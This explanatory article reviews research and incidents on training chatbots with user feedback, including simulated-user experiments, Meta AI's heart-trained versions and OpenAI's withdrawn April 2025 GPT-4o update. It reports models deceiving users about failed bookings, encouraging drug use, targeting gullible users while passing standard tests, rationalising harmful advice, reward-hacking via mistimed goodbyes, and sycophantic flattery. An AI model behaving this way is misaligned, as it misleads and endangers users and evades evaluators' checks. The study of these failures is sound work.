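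Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A separate annotator may favour agreement because it seems kind, but is less likely to share the user's mistaken belief. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, they should produce a larger gap than annotators' comparisons. The researchers did not test this.

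### Do real reward models have the gap?

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a simulated user either added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers by instructing the model to support the user and 64 by instructing it to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

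On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, and the theory predicts that light training would make the policy more accurate on those prompts.

The researchers tested that prediction with best-of-N selection, using drafts from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. The drafting model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The researchers derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but they did not test it.

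The direction of the effect is more convincing than the 30–40% figure. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, so those answers probably sounded more confident. A reward model may score confident answers higher whether or not they agree with the user. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The reward models were small and public, while companies often use much larger ones trained on private data.

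## What happened when models were trained on users' ratings?

The theory predicts that optimisation will amplify whatever users reward. Two studies trained chatbots on users' ratings and recorded how the chatbots changed. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so they could choose what those users rewarded. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI on heart reactions and tested them on the public. Both studies used 2024 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

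### Four simulated products

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected a chatbot to profit from misleading or indulging its users.

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error the user can't see | A reply that doesn't mention the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
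| Action advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful | Replies in conversations where the user did it and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users, rating replies from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which real users rarely give, but the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give feedback sparingly. The researchers therefore ranked the conversations by rating, counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. A batch of 160 conversations produced ten of each. The researchers updated the model with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, then collected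 a new batch from the updated model. They repeated this until satisfaction stopped rising.

This design removes the problem of unequal response rates. The most and least satisfied users always leave a rating, and they base it on their satisfaction, not on unrelated reasons such as ending a conversation. Any harm that emerged therefore came from what users liked, not from which users responded.

### What the models learned

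The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well at the start, except for some lapses in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin was a great idea before a critic's visit. It suggested that a transplant patient could safely skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, it congratulated the user on a successful booking. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

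Training usually has little effect on a behaviour that the model almost never shows beforehand. Here the model probably reached the behaviour in small steps, as slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings and each round of training made the next step more likely. Some of the behaviour also spread to new settings. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it as a booking assistant.

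### When few users reward harm

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who could give a harmful reply a good rating, and users who would not. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, like the notes a memory feature might keep. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

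Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while responding appropriately to everyone else. In one example, it was given two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant worker who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The model praised the "independent" version for admitting the harm his anger was causing, but told the "gullible" version that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance.

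A short calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Let s be the probability that a particular user is gameable. If encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by a and lowers anyone else's by b, it pays on average when

s × a > (1 − s) × b.

When a and b are equal, encouragement improves the model's ratings on average only if s exceeds 50%. Without information about individual users, the model can use only the overall figure of 2%, which is far too low. But if the profile identifies the gameable users, s is close to 100% for them and close to zero for the rest. The overall share then affects only how many examples the model has to learn from. Selecting the extremes may also help the model learn from so few examples. In a batch of 160, 2% is about three conversations, and if those earned top ratings, they would fill nearly a third of the ten thumbs-up places.

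Further experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, tested how obvious the cue identifying them had to be. In one, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than when their profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another experiment, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the model could distinguish them only by the user's second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

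These experiments don't show that a model could pick out 2% of users from faint hints, and Williams and colleagues accept that targeting depends partly on how easy the users are to identify. User feedback is still more vulnerable to this problem than annotators' feedback, because the rating comes from the person the model has been talking to. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

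### What the standard tests missed

The researchers ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's hints change the model's answers to quiz questions, and the second how much a user's stated feelings about a piece of work change the model's assessment of it. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in assessments | Toxicity |
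|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Two of the models trained entirely on gameable users scored visibly worse on two of the three tests. But the model that lied about bookings had exactly the same scores as before training, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The test questions contained no profile of a gullible user, so nothing in them triggered the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that someone has to inspect the model's answers to prompts like those used in training, which outsiders generally can't do.

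A developer who skimmed the trained model's reasoning for signs of bad intent would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no reasoning. The instructions repeatedly told the model to justify its goals, so they may have prompted some of these rationalisations.

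### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But the model's test scores, where lower is better, fell well below those of the untrained model, as the table shows. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought that adding safety data had worked.

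The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cut-off at 2. A fourth version used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The veto model could see the error and had been instructed to treat hiding one as deception, but it still let many such replies through.

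A better judge might fix that, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. The result in therapy talk and political questions is more worrying, because the vetoes removed most of the harmful conversations and the model became harmful anyway. It probably learned from the difference between the liked and disliked replies that remained. Suppose all of these score below the cut-off of 2 on the harm scale, but those with a thumbs-up average 1.9 and those with a thumbs-down average 1.2. The model would still learn to be more indulgent, and nothing in the data would keep it from going past 2. Even a judge that scored every conversation correctly would not prevent this.

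### How far to trust the simulation

The settings were unrealistic in some ways, since the booking tool always failed and users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. The experiments show that this kind of training produces targeted harm if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, so we can't infer from the results how many real users would.

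Real cases are weak evidence that training on user feedback causes harm. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, whatever their training method. Some users could also reward bad answers deliberately, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

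A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the details. The researchers adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users, half of whom were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others, and correlated that gap with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank.

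| Setting | Correlation between size and the harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer in therapy talk but worse in the other two settings. In therapy talk, the model played a therapist and received an explicit description of the user. In the other two, it was a general assistant and had to infer from the wording of a message what the user wanted to hear. Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the reversal to differences like these. Their measure may exaggerate the danger of larger models, because a small model that encouraged all users equally would have no gap.

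Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training algorithm. The earlier method picked the best and worst conversations from many different prompts, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a high rating. They compared five answers to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces behavior the model already shows fairly often, and found that this preserved some of the protection from earlier safety training. The simulated users also rewarded tone and personal attention, and in therapy conversations the larger models found harmless ways to please them. Harm is therefore not inevitable even when users would reward it, though the models in this study are well behind current ones.

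Training models on the approval of an audience, instead of the person in the conversation, has had similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models were explicitly told to stay truthful while competing for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

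### Training Meta AI on hearts

Han and colleagues compared their heart model's scores with the results of A/B tests on real users. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, none of them trained for hearts, the heart model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in hearts. The heart model therefore predicted hearts very well before anyone optimised against it.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. Only the weight on the heart model differed, at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each model wrote four drafts per prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty on distance from the starting model. In the live test, each version answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

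| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even the larger gain adds only roughly 280 to the existing 1,000 per million messages. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

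The helpfulness score fell by about 4% (0.07 points) at the lower heart weight and 16% (0.25 points) at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Under the reward-model formula, a drop of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss in helpfulness was therefore small at the lower weight and moderate at the higher one.

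The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are similar to the uses where hearts were already most common.

### Why the model said goodbye too early

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The one with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. In one comparison of replies to a user's greeting, the heart model gave the higher score to the reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

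The cause was that users tended to leave hearts at farewells. The heart model learned that farewells predict hearts. This was true in the conversations it was trained on, but most of those had already gone well before anyone said goodbye. The original chatbot seldom said goodbye at the wrong time, so the heart model had few examples of how users react to a mistimed farewell. During the chatbot's training, a draft with a farewell could therefore score higher than three drafts without one, even if the user had only just arrived.

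The other rewards did little to prevent this. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the same drafts as the heart model. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only for answers that score well on helpfulness, since a helpfulness model should give a farewell a good score at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

The chatbot may also have repeated its goodbyes because, after saying "bye" once, it copied its own earlier replies. In Meta's separate project on AI characters, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns.

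The goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking in the study, but they can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If goodbyes still received hearts at twice the average rate, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise total hearts by about 2%, while the observed rise was 28%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the figure. If 1,000 conversations of ten replies each receive ten hearts in total, the rate is 0.1% of replies. If those conversations end after eight replies and still receive ten hearts, the rate is 0.125%, a 25% increase. The published results don't include conversation length, so we can't tell how much this contributed.

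### Refusals and facts

Han and colleagues tried to stop the heart model from penalising valid refusals by filtering such cases out of its training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They then relied on the separate safety reward, which only partly worked, since safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. Tripling the heart weight didn't raise violations further, so the figures don't show that safety steadily worsens as the weight increases.

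The heart model was also poor at recognising factual answers, so it would probably have given a higher score to a letter with a few kind words and the wrong deadline than to a correct letter with no kind words. The results for the three versions include no measure of factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether training on hearts made the chatbot less accurate.

### When the test measures the reward

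The live test shows that giving modest weight to one kind of user feedback can noticeably change how a large chatbot behaves, and that real users respond to the change. Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, the training almost certainly caused the increase in hearts. But since the training rewarded hearts, the increase could mean either that people were happier with the chatbot or that it had become better at prompting hearts. The helpfulness and safety scores, which came from other sources, both got worse. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay active, but that correlation predates the training.

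Nie and colleagues had a more independent check, because they trained on predicted preferences but judged each new version of their chatbot by how much people used it. Their main reward model learned from annotators, so this did not test training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The twelfth version's replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on the reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on the one for internal test conversations. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis.

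The team concluded that they had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a preference above 65% as a warning sign. They used the thumbs-up classifier only as an extra score when choosing which drafts the model should imitate. They could see the failure because engagement fell while the reward rose. If Meta had judged the heart-trained chatbot by hearts alone, the version that said goodbye too early would have looked like the best of the three.

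## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and released it largely because users liked it. It withdrew the update within days and published a fairly detailed explanation on 2 May.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy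 cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Such a change works quickly because it requires no retraining, but it leaves the model's weights, and any tendencies learned in training, unchanged. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

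### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small training adjustments separately, then combining them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

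In OpenAI's view, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not disclose what that signal measures or how much weight it gave the thumbs. An invented example shows how the changes could have passed separate tests and still caused trouble together. Suppose that the starting policy flatters the user in 30% of its answers, that the primary reward scores flattering answers one point below plain ones, and that each of three changes gives flattering answers an extra 0.4 points. At a tilt strength of 10, the formula from Shapira and colleagues gives these results:

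| Changes included | Lead of flattering answers | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | under 0.01% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 0.1% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 5% |
| All three | +0.2 | 76% |

A developer who tested each change alone would see almost no flattery and would have no reason to expect the combined model to flatter in three quarters of its answers. The jump is abrupt because adding the third change reverses which kind of answer scores higher.

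The example treats all three changes as rewards, but OpenAI described only the thumbs ratings that way. It did not explain how fresher data could have contributed. It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The simulations by Williams and colleagues showed one possible mechanism, in which a chatbot indulged some users and not others based on short notes about each.

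### Why the A/B tests favoured the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. By their account, engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

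During training, the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pushed the model towards answers that users liked. The A/B test then favoured the version that users liked most. The test was not an independent check on the reward, because both relied on users' judgement.

Suppose users approve of 90% of flattering answers and 80% of plain ones (the numbers are invented). A model that flatters them 10% of the time gets 81% approval, and one that flatters them 60% of the time gets 86%. An A/B test would show a gain of five percentage points for the second model, and a model that always flattered would gain nine points over the first. Enrolling more users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

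OpenAI also had evidence from experienced staff, who spend time talking to each model before launch in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

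The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI's managers could have known more about the fault than the word "off" conveys.

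### The missing test

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy specifically, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block a release. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of launch review.

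Such a test was feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A developer can write prompts that contain a bad plan or a false belief, then have a grader check whether the model endorses it. The grader has no stake in the plan and isn't rating how pleasant the answer is, so flattery that pleases users need not affect the result. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no such test before launch and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec.

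Public complaints exposed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and these users may not have been typical. Their complaints are compatible with the A/B results, since people who mildly like a model can outnumber those who hate it. The setting probably mattered too, because someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may take praise for a business plan at face value. After the release, people could test the model with deliberately silly plans and show one another the praise they got.

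### How much did the thumbs reward contribute?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. To separate the causes, it would need an ablation, in which developers retrain a model without one of its ingredients and compare the results, but it published none. A full comparison would require eight training runs, because each of the three changes could be present or absent, and more if it covered the changes that OpenAI did not name.

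OpenAI had first given a different explanation, writing a few days earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH had also done well on daily return visits, so a longer-term measure of that kind might not have exposed the problem either.

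Later reporting puts more of the blame on user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that several teams examined the ingredients of HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That conclusion is more definite than anything in OpenAI's posts, but the article doesn't describe how the teams reached it. "Exchanges that users liked" could also refer to the new reward, to liked conversations that the model learned to imitate, or to both.

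The problem also probably predated the April update. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It later disclosed that it had adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. The reward that OpenAI introduced in April can't explain the chatbot's behavior in March, before HH existed, when Altman and other leaders had already received a flood of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

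Sam Schechner and colleagues of The Wall Street Journal describe a training method known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, in an article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the ones they preferred. Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily this way scored little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

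That success led engineers to keep using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. One person involved explained that a model is first trained to match users' preferences, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This describes training a reward model on users' votes and then optimising strongly against it.

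The evidence suggests that OpenAI's reliance on what users preferred made GPT-4o more sycophantic over several updates, and that the thumbs reward probably added to the problem. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous employees, and nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs reward contributed. It is also unclear how new that reward was. In its first post, OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it presented the thumbs reward as an addition. Perhaps the company had previously used the ratings only to select training examples.

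Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for cases that developed over months. GG and other versions of GPT-4o are more relevant, though how far any chatbot caused these crises remains disputed.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

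In its May post, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to make sycophancy tests part of launch review, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad the company had published the details but thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

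OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, released in August, to be less sycophantic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might provoke a bad answer, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, GPT-5's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

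OpenAI had lacked this kind of live measurement in April. It used a random sample of answers, including those nobody had rated, and counted sycophancy whether or not the user was pleased. But the figures were preliminary, and OpenAI published only the relative change. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The measurement also doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with HH, the version OpenAI had withdrawn, because the comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o.

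OpenAI does not specify whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores. If it did, GPT-5 might have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the grader recognises, and the test would have missed the rest. Even so, a grader is a more independent check than a user who has just been flattered. Some outside evidence also suggests that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

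Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. On 3 October OpenAI updated the default model again, this time for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. Those standards cover how well the model recognises and responds to distress, so the figure does not measure sycophancy in general.

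OpenAI kept using user feedback in training. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as which answers users prefer and when they switch models. Schechner and colleagues report that the company adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. Yet in December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, Altman told staff in a "code red" memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave a top position on LM Arena as an example of the goal. He believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user signals. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

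Outsiders can't easily judge whether that balance has held. Some users still complain that the chatbot flatters everyone. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tried five ways of provoking flattery and came away with a better impression, but five attempts by one person can't settle the matter. Courts and regulators may provide more evidence. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. If the company ever retrained the April update without the thumbs reward, the result may be in those records.

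## Are retention and other behavioural measures less skewed?

Users were more likely to come back daily to HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, so return visits can mislead as well as thumbs ratings. Behavioural measures still have a large advantage over ratings because they cover everyone. Someone who never rates an answer still returns the next day or stays away, and keeps a piece of code or deletes it. Both response rates in the formula for the thumbs-up share therefore become 100%, which removes the distortion from unequal response.

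The weak point is the link between behaviour and quality. Suppose that 42% of new users return within a week if their first answer was good and 38% if it was bad. If q is the share of good first answers, then

retention = q × 42% + (1 − q) × 38%.

Raising q from 80% to 85% would be an achievement, but it would increase retention only from 41.2% to 41.4%. An A/B test would need about 950,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most users who return do so for other reasons, such as habit, a new question, a subscription they have already paid for, or wanting company.

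Retention can even be higher after a worse answer. Suppose that 1,000 tenants get a correct letter and another 1,000 get a letter with the wrong deadline. In each group, 300 return within a month about something unrelated. Another 100 from the second group return because the wrong deadline caused another dispute with the landlord. Retention is then 30% for the correct letter and 40% for the wrong one. Users who quit don't say why, so the developer can't tell whether they were disappointed, found a cheaper product or got their deposit back.

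### First-day reactions and later retention

Before choosing hearts as a training signal, Han and colleagues checked whether early reactions predict who keeps using Meta AI. They counted a user as retained if that person was active 8 to 14 days after their first active day. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving), and controlled for factors such as each user's number of prompts and image requests on the first day. The last column below converts their odds into percentages, using an invented starting rate of 30%.

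| Ten-point rise in the first-day ratio of | Odds of retention multiplied by | Retention, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

All three results are statistically significant and in the direction a developer would hope for, with praise associated with staying and complaint with leaving. But ten points is an enormous change. If the ratio means the share of a user's messages that drew the reaction, ten points is one more heart in every ten messages, about a hundred times the average rate. The more heavily heart-trained version of Meta AI raised hearts from roughly 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused retention, a rise of that size would multiply the odds of retention by about 1.0002, or about five more retained users in every 100,000.

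The regression also gives little reason to think that hearts cause retention. It compares different people, and someone delighted with a new chatbot may both give hearts and come back, whatever the answers were like. Training changes only the answers, so training for more hearts may not increase retention.

A developer might prefer to train on retention itself instead of hearts. Han and colleagues caution that signals that are very long-term, or unrelated to particular responses, are much harder to model. A user who receives forty answers in the first week provides only one yes-or-no retention signal at the end of the second. If the developer labels all forty answers "retained", the best and the worst of them get the same label. A classifier trained on such labels would probably learn more about which users tend to stay than about which answers were good.

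### Choosing releases by engagement

Retention and similar measures are easier to use for comparing whole models, because the developer doesn't need to know which answer made the difference. Nie and colleagues judged each new version of Meta's AI characters this way, using two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of the share of periods in which the user engaged

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all.

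If the periods are days, someone who chats on two days out of seven adds 2/7 to the average for breadth. Depth could be the number of messages per active user, but this can mislead on its own because it leaves out anyone who stopped engaging. Suppose 500 people send 5,000 messages, an average of ten each, and a new version drives away 100 casual users who sent two each. The other 400 still send 4,800 messages, or twelve each, so depth rises by 20% although the product has lost a fifth of its users. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

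For each test, Meta typically served the new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, and compared them over seven days. The table covers the eight versions released after the product's public launch in July 2024. Its last column is the win rate, which is how often Meta's reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's on user prompts.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate |
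|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions gaining on both measures. Each measure rose for seven versions, but not the same seven, so only six gained on both. Some of the changes, including both of version 8's, are too small to distinguish from zero.

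After version 12 failed, the team set a ceiling on win rates, which it now aims to keep below 65% and ideally around 60%. The evidence for that exact ceiling is thin, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful of the eight. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between its two win rates. Its win rate on Meta's internal test conversations was only 43.7%, 27 points below its win rate on users' prompts. The gap was 3 points for version 11 and 11 points for version 14. A large gap therefore looks like a better warning than a high win rate alone, though either rule rests on one bad release.

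That reward model had learned from annotators, so version 12 shows that behavioural measures can reveal when a policy has over-optimised a different reward. It doesn't show how reliable those measures would remain if Meta trained directly on them.

Engagement also depends on much besides the quality of replies. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only baseline, as much as the whole gain for that version. The tests could also barely detect losses in skills that people rarely want from a character. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, version 14 scored 55.8%, against 86.0% for the Llama model that Meta had started from. That may be a sensible trade for an entertainment product, but a general assistant could gain users in the same way while getting worse at something a minority of them depended on.

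### Training on what programmers keep

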